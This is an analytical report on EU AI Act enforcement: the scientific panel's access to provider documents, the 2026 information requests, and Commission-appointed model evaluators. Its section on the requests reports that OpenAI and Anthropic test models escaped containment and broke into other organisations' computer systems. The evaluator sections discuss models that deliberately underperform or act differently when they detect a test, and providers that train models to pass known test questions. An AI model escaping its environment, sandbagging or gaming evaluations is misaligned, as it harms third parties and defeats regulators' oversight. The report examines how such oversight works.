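The panel could also alert the AI Office without first requesting documents. An alert requires only a reason to suspect and may rest on information that members gathered themselves. If 31 members found the public tests worrying enough, they could send the alert and leave the Commission to collect the documents under its own powers. That would be quicker, but the AI Office could more easily dismiss an alert based on tests in which the model refused most of the questions.

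### What the consultation changed

The Commission published its draft of the regulation on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. It adopted the final version on 7 March 2025.

The most direct challenge on secrecy came from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) asked the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets from the rules on requests for documents. It argued that panel members should have the information they need, and that the Commission should rely on their duty under Article 339 to protect it. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) concentrated on making alerts easier to issue and publishing more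 of the panel's work.

| Subject | Draft, October 2024 | Request in the consultation | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to providers | No financial or other interests in a provider | ICCL: a declared conflict of interest should disqualify the candidate | No employment or contract that could affect independence; members declare other interests |
| Time to decide on a request for documents | No deadline | ICCL: a maximum period | Two weeks from the complete request |
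| Votes needed for an alert | Qualified majority | Future of Life Institute: simple majority | Simple majority of members |
| Trade secrets as a factor in requests | Included | ICCL: delete | Kept |
| Openness about the AI Office's decisions | No publication | ICCL: publish decisions on requests, with reasons; Future of Life Institute: publish summaries of decisions on alerts | Regular reports to the Member States' AI Board on requests; no duty to publish |

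Civil society groups got a faster procedure and a lower threshold for alerts, but not the changes they wanted on secrecy and openness. The Future of Life Institute also wanted contributors to have access to the documents, which the final text grants. It proposed that access last for the length of the task plus 30 days, but the Commission left the period to the AI Office. The Commission also did not adopt the institute's suggestion to publish alerts without naming the model or the provider, which would have told the public about a danger with little risk to anyone's trade secrets.

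The final rule on conflicts of interest is weaker than the draft. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that the draft required members to have no conflicts of interest, while the final rule requires only that they be independent of providers. A member who owned shares in an AI company would have broken the draft rule. Under the final rule, the member must declare the shares and the AI Office must decide what to do about them. Under Article 5, the members recommend a chair and the Commission appoints one, so LexisNexis is wrong to report that the panel's choice no longer needs the Commission's approval.

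Other respondents were more interested in who would sit on the panel. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small software developers, asked for experts who understood small businesses in its *Response to the EC consultation on the AI scientific panel* (2024), and did not raise trade secrets. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a professional society for computing, wanted the Commission to define the panel's work before capping its membership. Its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) also warned that a limit of three experts per country could exclude rare skills found only in certain regions. The Commission kept both the country limit and the overall cap of 60 members, but promised to review the cap in the light of experience.

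The draft already protected trade secrets, so the Commission did not add that protection in response to these comments. Companies may have argued for it earlier, while the Act itself was under negotiation.

In its response, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2024) asked whether the panel could issue opinions without review by the AI Office, which bears on the panel's independence. The final regulation does not address this directly, but it contains no step at which the AI Office approves an opinion, and Article 68(4) of the Act forbids members from taking instructions from anyone. The AI Office exerts its influence earlier, when it decides what the members may read.

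### The argument over double protection

Even if members already owe professional secrecy, the simplest reason for the Commission to count trade secrets against giving them access is that each additional reader adds risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who reads a training recipe has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, by carelessness or on purpose. The chance of a leak is then about 3% with three readers and about 45% with 60. A duty of secrecy lowers the chance for each reader, but the total risk still grows with the number of readers.

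The penalties for a leak are also weak. Dismissal would do little to deter someone whose term is about to end, and the provider may have to sue in a national court. The provider could fairly object to relying on these penalties to prevent leaks.

Secrecy also does little about a reader who remembers the information without disclosing it, as the European Court of Justice recognised in SEP. Because members may join another AI developer as soon as their term ends, restricting access is the only part of the procedure that addresses this problem.

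Confidentiality safeguards also affect whether providers trust the regulator. Heiber, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, complained of a lack of robust security measures for the sensitive data that the AI Office would store. The trade association CCIA Europe (2026) said that a draft of the later regulation on model evaluations had disproportionately weak safeguards for source code and trade secrets. Neither was writing about the scientific panel, and both represent companies that would rather disclose less. Their concern is still reasonable, because a provider that has to answer an information request can choose to answer frankly or minimally, and a regulator may not be able to tell which it has done.

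The AI Act would have prevented the Commission from relying on secrecy alone. Article 91(3) allows a request on the panel's behalf only where access is "necessary and proportionate", and an implementing regulation cannot remove a condition the Act imposes. An official assessing proportionality will consider the harm to the provider even if the regulation does not mention trade secrets. The ICCL's deletions would therefore have changed the emphasis of the rules more than their effect.

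However, the double protection also lets the AI Office control what information its own advisers can obtain. The panel exists partly to notice what the AI Office has missed. The European Commission's *Recital 163* explains that the panel's alerts should trigger follow-ups such as investigations, and that the panel needs a way to obtain information for this purpose. But the AI Office helps to run the panel's secretariat and decides whether a request is necessary. The Commission, of which the AI Office is part, appoints the rapporteur and makes the final decision on whether to write to the provider. If the AI Office saw nothing wrong with a model, it could honestly conclude that the panel didn't need certain documents, even if those documents would reveal a problem.

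The AI Office's control over fees and requests for help strengthens its position. Rapporteurs and contributors receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office requested, so members who pursue their own suspicions do so unpaid. National authorities that want the panel's help must also apply through the AI Office, which can refuse requests it finds unnecessary or disproportionate, taking into account how much work the panel can handle.

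The test for access is also demanding. The rapporteur has to show that a refusal would prevent the task from being carried out, so a document that would only make the advice much better may not qualify. In the hospital example, the AI Office could correctly reply that the panel can still give an opinion based on the public version, even though that opinion would be worth little.

The AI Office also has to weigh a provider's trade secrets before anyone has claimed them, because the regulation has no stage at which the provider is heard. The experts must prove their need for access, while the AI Office has to guess what the provider's secrets are, and a cautious official is likely to overestimate them. Margoni and King, who wrote mainly about the public summaries of training data that the Act requires, argue that the provider should have to substantiate its claim to secrecy, and that a competent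 authority should then decide and record reasons that others can review. Providers may exaggerate when they do make claims. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025), companies can obstruct the Act's transparency duties by claiming basic functions of their systems as proprietary. The panel members may be best able to spot such a claim, but they are still waiting for access when the AI Office decides.

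The lack of a hearing also harms the provider, which has no formal chance to object to a particular reader. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish the names of the rapporteur and contributors for a task. A company that knew the rapporteur was negotiating for a job with its main rival would have good reason to object, and the AI Office might not know about the negotiations. Asking the provider for its views on the three named readers would protect its secrets better than leaving officials to guess them.

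Most of the arguments for double protection are reasons to have few readers, which the regulation achieves by limiting access to three people. Those arguments are much weaker reasons to refuse the request altogether. If the AI Office grants the request, the provider's secrets go to officials who already owe the same duty under Article 339, and then to three experts who have signed declarations and read the documents through a secure system. On the illustrative figures above, those three experts add a risk of about 3%. That may be too much risk for model weights or a complete training recipe when a test report would be enough. Refusing to share the test report itself seems to protect only the provider's reputation.

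If the AI Office is worried about a particular rapporteur seeing the documents, it can also insist that the rapporteur read them on its premises, or ask the Commission to appoint someone else. It should consider both options before refusing on confidentiality grounds, but the regulation does not require it to.

The practical effect of this gatekeeping depends on how often the AI Office refuses requests and why. The Office must report regularly on the requests it receives and its decisions to the AI Board, which is made up of Member State representatives. This gives governments some means of noticing if the Office refuses its advisers' requests too readily. The regulation gives the panel no right of appeal, and members who wanted to complain publicly about a refusal would first have to work out how much of it was confidential.

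## The first information requests to AI providers, 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers, and it first used that power three weeks later. By early December it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to questions about models that escaped during testing. The scientific panel helped write those questions. The public record does not show whether any of its members has read the replies.

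### The requests of 24 August

Before August, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these dialogues remain a "first tool of choice", and the AI Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first formal requests date from 24 August and are titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

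The Commission did not name the recipients, but they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). A Commission spokesman quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright.

Reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about security. Borak describes a single group of more than 30 companies. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, more than 30 companies received requests about copyright, while selected developers of the most advanced models received requests about security. Mätzler describes a common request with extra questions for some providers, which may explain both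 versions.

The security questions covered how developers protect their models and infrastructure, and how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. They also covered what access developers give external evaluators, how they respond to the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. A thief could use a frank answer about theft to plan how to take the weights, so the answer would be sensitive even though a rival could not build a product from it.

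Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Those developers may have disclosed just as much, but the Act appears to tie its fines for misleading answers to formal requests, so what a provider says in a dialogue may carry less legal risk.

### What "simple request" means

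The term "information request" is familiar from EU competition law, under which the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request, which the company may ignore, or by formal decision, which it must answer. Article 91 of the AI Act describes only one kind of request, which the provider must answer.

| | Competition law: simple request | Competition law: decision | AI Act: Article 91 request |
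|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for no answer, or an incomplete one | None, unless the answer misleads | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Court challenge before answering | Normally impossible | Possible | Unsettled |

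In a cartel case, a company that receives a simple request can leave out a trade secret without risking a fine, as long as the omission does not make the rest of its answer misleading. An AI provider that did the same would risk a large fine. The provider could argue that the Commission had given the request a title that normally means an answer is voluntary, but it could hardly claim that it had no warning, because Article 91(4) requires every request to state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

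The title may matter more to a provider that wants a court to rule before it hands anything over. EU courts hear challenges only to acts with binding legal effects, and a simple request in competition law has none. SEP could go to court over its gas contract because the Commission had demanded the contract by decision. An Article 91 request looks binding because ignoring it can lead to a fine, but the Commission could cite the title to argue that it is not.

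### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

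The exact date of the requests about the break-ins is unclear. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. In an interview reported on 10 October in InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), Virkkunen said OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests, but she may have meant the August round.

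The Commission later summarised the questions in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices as a result.

The companies could dispute the Commission's right to request the information. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official held that the Act becomes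 enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The Commission has a good case for at least some of its questions. Article 91 covers information needed to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and a provider of a systemic-risk model must assess that model's risks and keep it secure. An escape in the laboratory can be evidence of how well the provider does this, even if the test itself was exempt. Questions about a model that the company never released in the EU are harder to justify. In September the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

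The exemption gives a provider a better argument for withholding information than trade secrecy does. If the exemption applies, the Commission is not allowed to request the information at all, whereas trade secrecy only affects what the Commission may do with the information after receiving it.

### What is known about the replies

Both companies have replied. In early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was assessing the replies, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January, as Stanciuc reports.

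The news coverage up to 6 December does not mention any provider claiming trade secrecy, redacting a document or refusing to answer. Euractiv asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral about the August requests, but none had responded before publication. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered Bloomberg's questions in December.

This silence is weak evidence, because a provider has little reason to announce that it withheld something, and Article 78 prevents the Commission from disclosing confidential parts of a reply. The AI Office's rejection of the voluntary documents also does not show that the companies were protecting secrets. The documents may have covered fewer incidents, or given less detail, than the AI Office wanted.

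The companies also have reasons for discretion besides competition, because a full list of containment failures would be useful to anyone suing them. The US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, and a non-profit organisation has sued OpenAI over one of the break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the lawsuit meritless.

In the Akzo Nobel case, the hearing officer gave no special protection to a fined company's interest in hiding what it had done. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Pergan's position, because the Commission has not found that either broke the AI Act. They therefore have a reasonable claim to keep damaging passages out of any publication, but they cannot withhold those passages from the Commission on that basis.

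### Fines for an incomplete or misleading reply

The fines in Article 101 also apply to a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, with the same ceiling as for refusing to answer. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a provider's annual turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The provider can ask the European Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the Court can also increase it.

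Article 99 sets a lower maximum fine, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI products. That maximum does not apply to a provider's answers under Article 91.

The AI Act also sets the same maximum fine for misleading the Commission as for breaking the Act's main rules on general-purpose models. In competition law, a company can be fined up to 1% of its turnover for a misleading answer and up to 10% for joining a cartel, so it may pay less by hiding the evidence. An AI provider has less to gain from hiding a breach, although it may still do so in the hope that nobody will notice.

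The Act gives providers no right to withhold trade secrets, so confidentiality does not excuse an incomplete reply. A provider that blacks out a page has intentionally left information out. If it marks and explains the gap, the reply is probably not misleading, and the Commission may treat the breach as less serious when it sets the fine. A provider that removes the page without saying so is in a much weaker position. A promise of secrecy to an outside testing company would not justify withholding information either, because a private contract cannot override the Act.

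A provider with a real concern should raise it before the deadline. It can argue that the Commission does not need the information to assess compliance, or offer a less sensitive document that answers the same question. If the Commission insists, the provider can hand over the material and mark what is secret. Marking it would also put the provider in a stronger position than Adams if the information later leaked.

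Competition law recognises some narrow grounds for withholding information, and AI providers would probably invoke them too. A company need not hand over correspondence with independent lawyers about its defence, and the Commission cannot force it to admit an infringement. But the company must still supply existing documents and answer factual questions, which for an AI provider would include how often a model escaped.

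### Whether the panel has read the replies

The Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete reply only if someone notices what is missing. An employee could report the omission through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and would then have much the same claim to anonymity as Adams had. Otherwise the AI Office depends on readers who know enough to spot the gap.

Virkkunen attended the panel's special meeting on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, the experts there raised concerns about poor security and safety practices at leading laboratories and said that many incidents might go unreported. The European Commission says the panel has since contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

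The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. The AI Office updated members on its first enforcement actions, and the members discussed the scope of their early work on subjects including evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission does not say in its account of the meeting whether the update covered the companies' replies, or whether any member had read them.

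It also does not say which procedure the panel used to contribute its questions. It refers to "the AI Office's requests", which suggests that the panel advised on requests the AI Office was sending anyway. The timing also suggests this. If these are the requests that Euronews reported on 14 October, the panel had at most five days to contribute, which would be very quick for the formal route through a rapporteur.

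The formal route is designed to give the rapporteur and two contributors access to the answer, but helping to draft one of the AI Office's own requests does not by itself give a member access to anything. The AI Office could still ask members, who are already bound to secrecy, to assess the replies, but no published document shows that it has done so.

The AI Office can let the panel write questions at little risk, because doing so exposes none of a provider's secrets. Judging the answers requires at least as much expertise. Suppose a provider replies that its models breached containment four times. With a broader definition of a breach, it might honestly have reported 40. An expert would want to know what the provider counted as a breach, whether it included attempts its safeguards stopped, and how many test runs left records it could search.

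Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes a related argument about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lets providers decide what is relevant to disclose. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model was able to help but unwilling. OpenAI disclosed this choice, but a reader who missed it would misunderstand the score. Martino Lena regards access as only a first step, and Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside laboratories would also be only a first step.

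The AI Office has few experts of its own. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. More than 30 companies are due to reply, so even three extra people to read the most technical answers would help.

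The AI Office would have to choose those readers carefully. In its August requests, it asked how providers work with external evaluators, so a reply may describe dealings with an organisation that employs a panel member. That member may be best able to tell whether the reply is accurate, but also has a personal stake in what the AI Office concludes.

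## Evaluators appointed by the Commission

When a provider's written answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. If a provider states that its models breached containment four times, a tester may be able to check that by searching the records of the test runs. Appointed evaluators can see far more than the three panel members who read the answer to an information request, and they can take more away with them, in files or in memory.

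### When the Commission may test a model

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation on either of these grounds:

- The AI Office needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the AI Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- The AI Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

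The AI Office must consult the AI Board first, but it does not need the Board's approval.

If the Commission decided that OpenAI's or Anthropic's replies to its information requests about the escaped models were insufficient, it could evaluate the companies' models for compliance. It could also evaluate them to investigate a systemic risk, without sending an information request first.

The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

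Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 contains the practical rules. According to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Commission took comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026. It adopted the final text on 20 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date the regulation entered into force, eight days after the Commission gained the power to evaluate models.

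Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission requests access by adopting a decision, which the provider can challenge in the EU's General Court. To keep evaluators out while the case is pending, the provider would also need an interim order. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the business association AI & Partners objected that the draft offered no way to contest the terms of access before complying. The final text does not add a way to do so.

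The Commission will probably need outside help with this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July.

### What access the Commission can demand

The European Commission's regulation lists several forms of access, and a decision can combine them. The most limited is an application programming interface (API), which lets an evaluator's software send the model questions and collect the answers.

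| Form of access | What an evaluator could find out | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| API | How the model answers thousands of test questions, and how often its safeguards fail | Little more than a paying customer sees, unless the version is unreleased |
| Internal access | Which tests worried the staff, and which versions they held back | Unreleased products, plans and internal discussions |
| Source code | Whether a safety filter runs on every request, and whether the provider's test software counts failures correctly | Methods that a skilled reader can remember and rebuild |
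| Model weights | What the model can do after someone trains its safeguards away, and what happens inside it as it answers | The finished model, if somebody copies the files |
| Hosting infrastructure | Whether a thief could get in or the model could get out, and whether customers use the same version that the evaluator tested | The layout of the provider's defences, and possibly customers' data |
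| Inspecting and modifying the system state | Whether hidden instructions change the answers, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test | The hidden instructions, and intermediate reasoning that a rival could use as training data |
| Everything an employee can access | How the provider reached its conclusions about safety | Whatever the employee can open |

The regulation does not define "internal access" or "system state", so the entries for them follow the ordinary technical meaning of the words.

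Martino Lena points out that safety depends partly on decisions that providers do not have to disclose as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Internal access would help where written answers do not, because an evaluator who can read staff messages may find out who stopped a test and why.

The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum technical requirements, including for speed. Without such requirements, a provider could limit evaluators to ten questions an hour, and a test of 5,000 questions would take about three weeks.

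The evaluators could work with the weights without receiving a copy, by running their experiments on the provider's own machines, on a system that does not let them download the files. The regulation allows this arrangement but does not require it. The AI Act limits the Commission to data that is strictly necessary, and a second copy would create another place from which the weights could be stolen, so the Commission should have a good reason before it demands one.

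For an open-weight model, whose provider has already published the weights, this form of access exposes nothing new.

### How the Commission chooses evaluators

The Commission can appoint an evaluator in several ways under Article 4 of the regulation. It can publish a call for applicants and choose from those who apply, or use the call to draw up a standing list from which it may later pick people without a further selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire an evaluator under the EU's public procurement rules.

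According to PPC Land, the draft had made an "open and transparent" selection procedure the normal route. A standing list is quicker, which matters if a dangerous model is already on sale, but people outside the Commission might not learn why it chose one candidate on the list over another.

An evaluator can be an organisation as well as an individual. The regulation requires the Commission to check for shared ownership, governance and management, which makes sense mainly for organisations.

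Evaluators must meet the criteria that Article 68(2) of the AI Act sets for panel members. They need expertise in AI, independence from every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. When it judges independence, the Commission must take into account:

- ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
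- the expert's previous appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission;
- the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

None of these automatically excludes an expert. The Commission could still appoint someone who worked under contract for a rival six months ago if it was satisfied that they were now independent.

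The regulation is much vaguer about competence. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) asked for guidance to ensure that some evaluators had strong statistical skills. The final text leaves the selection criteria to each call for applicants. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says the AI Office is developing a system to score external evaluators' qualifications and independence. But the workshop on that system did not cover the requirements for experts whom the Commission appoints, according to the Commission's call for participants.

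A panel member acting as a rapporteur has to persuade the AI Office that they need each document they request. If the Commission appoints the same person as an evaluator, they no longer have to do this and may get access to everything an employee can see. The Commission still has to justify its own demand for access.

The trade association CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) objected to direct appointments, partly because the panel's main tasks include raising alerts. A member who voted to warn the AI Office about a model has some personal interest in a test confirming the warning. That is a good reason not to appoint the people who drafted an alert to test the same model, but a weak reason to exclude the whole panel. The Commission could not have excluded the whole panel anyway, because Article 92 expressly allows it to appoint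 evaluators from the panel.

### How the evaluators are bound

Article 3 of the regulation requires evaluators to comply with Article 339 of the Treaty and commit to keeping sensitive information confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act.

The regulation also requires the Commission to assess, before appointing an expert, whether the expert has, or has access to, protocols for keeping information secure. The expert must commit to maintaining appropriate protocols throughout the appointment. Experts must also follow the Act's rules for authorities in Article 78(2), including the duty to delete data as soon as they no longer need it.

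An evaluator should be able to delete the data sooner than the Commission can, because evaluators usually have no further use for it once they have handed over their report and the supporting files. The regulation does not require the evaluator to certify the deletion or anyone to check it.

If the Commission hires a testing company, the company is the "expert", and the regulation does not say whether each employee has to sign a commitment. The employees owe confidentiality under Article 78 of the Act, but the provider would have a clearer claim against an employee who had also signed a commitment. The Commission could easily require employees to sign one in its contract with the company.

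Each evaluator makes the same kind of declaration of interests as a panel member. Article 3 does not say whether the Commission must publish it.

The Commission may end an appointment on any of these grounds:

- A material change in the expert's circumstances puts their independence in serious doubt.
- The expert fails to maintain adequate measures to keep business secrets confidential.
- A provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria for appointment.

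The first ground, a change of circumstances, does not cover an expert who hid an old consultancy contract, because that contract already existed when the expert was appointed. Unless the appointment contract covers concealment, the Commission might have to wait for the provider to prove the point under the third ground.

The third ground contains a drafting error. It refers to observations under paragraph 4, which is about Article 78(2), but the provider's right to submit observations is in paragraph 5. A court would almost certainly read the reference as paragraph 5.

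Providers cannot veto the Commission's choice of expert. They may submit reasoned observations that an expert, including one already appointed, lacks the required expertise, independence or ability, but even if they prove this, the Commission may end the appointment but does not have to. The regulation does not require the Commission to name experts to the provider before appointing them, or to wait for the provider's comments. A provider will soon meet an evaluator who works in its offices, but if the evaluator tests the model through an API, the provider might not learn who it was until the test is over, if at all.

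It is reasonable to refuse providers a veto because they could use it to reject every expert known for finding problems. Giving the provider a week to comment before the evaluator starts would carry much less risk of obstruction. The provider may know about a lawsuit or a job offer that the Commission does not, and that information is most useful before the expert has seen the source code.

### The dispute over the March draft

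Industry groups mainly wanted the Commission to reduce the evaluators' access. The software trade association BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked it to delete several forms of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supported deep access but called for stricter rules on who could have it.

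| Request | Made by | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| API access first, and anything deeper only as a last resort | CCIA Europe | No order of preference; access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Delete source code and third-party access to weights | BSA | Both kept |
| Delete employee-level access | BSA | Kept, and access "is not limited to" that level |
| Allow evaluators to inspect the system state but not modify it | BSA | Modifying kept, "during interaction with the model" |
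| Delete the power to have logging disabled | CCIA Europe, BSA | Kept, with narrower wording |
| A dialogue with the provider before every request for access | BSA | Still optional |
| A say in how providers share live data | CCIA Europe | The Commission may invite the provider's proposals |
| A right to object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Reasoned observations, but no veto |
| Deletion of data when an expert's contract ends | CCIA Europe | Deletion when the expert no longer needs the data |
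| Security protocols as a strict condition of appointment | CCIA Europe | The Commission must assess them; no minimum standard |
| Prevent one expert from testing competing providers | CCIA Europe | Previous appointments count; no ban |
| Declarations of interest | Uuk | Required |
| Dismissal of experts who lose their independence | Uuk | Allowed, but not compulsory |
| No job with a provider for 12 months afterwards | Uuk | No such rule |
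| Published summaries of the findings | Uuk | No duty to publish |

The Commission made concessions on how experts handle information and on their independence, but kept almost all of its access. On employee-level access, the final text is worse for the industry groups than the draft was. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft's list of forms of access seemed open-ended, and the final text makes clear that it is.

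#### Weights and source code

BSA argued that evaluators do not need the weights, because the AI Office could achieve its aims with controlled API access, joint testing, or a secure system that leaves the weights in the developer's custody. It cited a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights. It also warned that a European demand for weights would encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law.

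Uuk had already responded to this kind of argument. He wrote that testing through an API can miss a model that deliberately underperforms, and that access to weights and infrastructure helps detect risks that such tests cannot detect.

An evaluator on a secure system can experiment directly on the weights without being able to take them away, which meets most of Uuk's concern and most of BSA's. But BSA also asked the Commission to remove every reference to third-party access to weights, which could have given a provider grounds to refuse even this arrangement. The final text permits the secure system but does not guarantee it. No wording in an EU regulation could fully answer BSA's remaining worry about other governments.

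The demand to delete the reference to source code could not have achieved much, because Article 92 of the Act explicitly allows the Commission to request source code.

CCIA Europe had a better legal argument for API access first. Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means", which the association read as giving APIs priority. The wording does not quite establish that priority. But if the Commission could answer its question through an API, a demand for source code is hard to describe as strictly necessary under Article 78. The Commission must also give reasons for each request, and a provider could fairly expect it to explain why an API was not enough.

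The Commission can evaluate a provider's compliance only if it has found the provider's information insufficient, but it can investigate systemic risk without such a finding. The association was therefore only partly right that access must be a last resort.

Uuk also asked the Commission to state that evaluators may test a model with and without its safeguards, which is essential for the question about the hospital network. The final text does not mention versions without safeguards, but it probably covers them, because the list of forms of access is not exhaustive and a safeguard that blocks every question about hacking could count as a constraint that impedes the evaluation.

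Many providers rent their servers from cloud companies and, as BSA pointed out, may have no right to give the Commission access to them. BSA suggested that the Commission deal with the hosting company directly. The final regulation still refers simply to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model, so a provider could face a demand that it cannot meet alone.

#### Logging

Providers normally record who connects to their systems and what they do there. The draft allowed the Commission to make a provider "disable and remove" any logging that could record the Commission's access. PPC Land and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* both report that the draft allowed this only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The final text keeps this limit but drops the words "and remove". A provider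 may still have to switch its logging off for a time.

Uuk defended the power because a provider could watch the tests and adapt its model's behaviour. Suppose the evaluators ask 200 questions about breaking into hospital software and plan a second round a week later. A provider that can read the questions could train the model to refuse those 200. The model's score would improve, but it would still help an amateur who asked a different question.

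BSA replied that without logs the provider cannot verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. If the Commission had switched off the logs and stolen weights appeared on a criminal forum a month after the evaluation, the provider would struggle to show whether they had left through an evaluator's account or an employee's. It would need that evidence to sue the Commission's expert or to claim damages from the Union.

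The least self-interested criticism came from the Actuarial Association of Europe, whose members use AI models in insurance and pensions and support strong scrutiny of those models. It noted that inspectors usually treat a record of their access as a safeguard, and that disabling it could make it harder for the Commission to justify measures against a provider. A provider that challenged a fine in court would probably ask how the evaluators obtained each result.

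The legal objections are less convincing. BSA said that the power had no basis in the text of Article 92, but Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out the detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluations, which can plausibly include rules on logging. CCIA Europe argued that switching off logs conflicts with the provider's duty under the AI Act to keep its model secure, but the Commission could hardly fine a provider for obeying the Commission's own decision. CCIA Europe's other argument, that regulators such as data protection authorities may require the same logs, is harder to dismiss.

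Restricting only part of the logging could give both sides most of what they want. The provider could stop recording the evaluators' questions and the model's answers, but continue to record which accounts connected and how much data left the system. Copying the weights would show up as a very large transfer, and the size of a transfer reveals almost nothing about the questions. BSA's proposal of a jointly agreed logging protocol is similar, and the words "to the extent necessary" should oblige the Commission to prefer such a partial order where it would work.

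The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log while the provider's logging is off. The Commission should keep one anyway, so that it can defend its findings in court and investigate a leak.

### Whether an expert can unlearn a secret

CCIA Europe complained that the draft allowed one expert to test the models of several competing providers. It warned that the expert might unintentionally leak information, or might give every provider the same advice and leave them all with the same weaknesses. The final regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's previous appointments, apparently in response.

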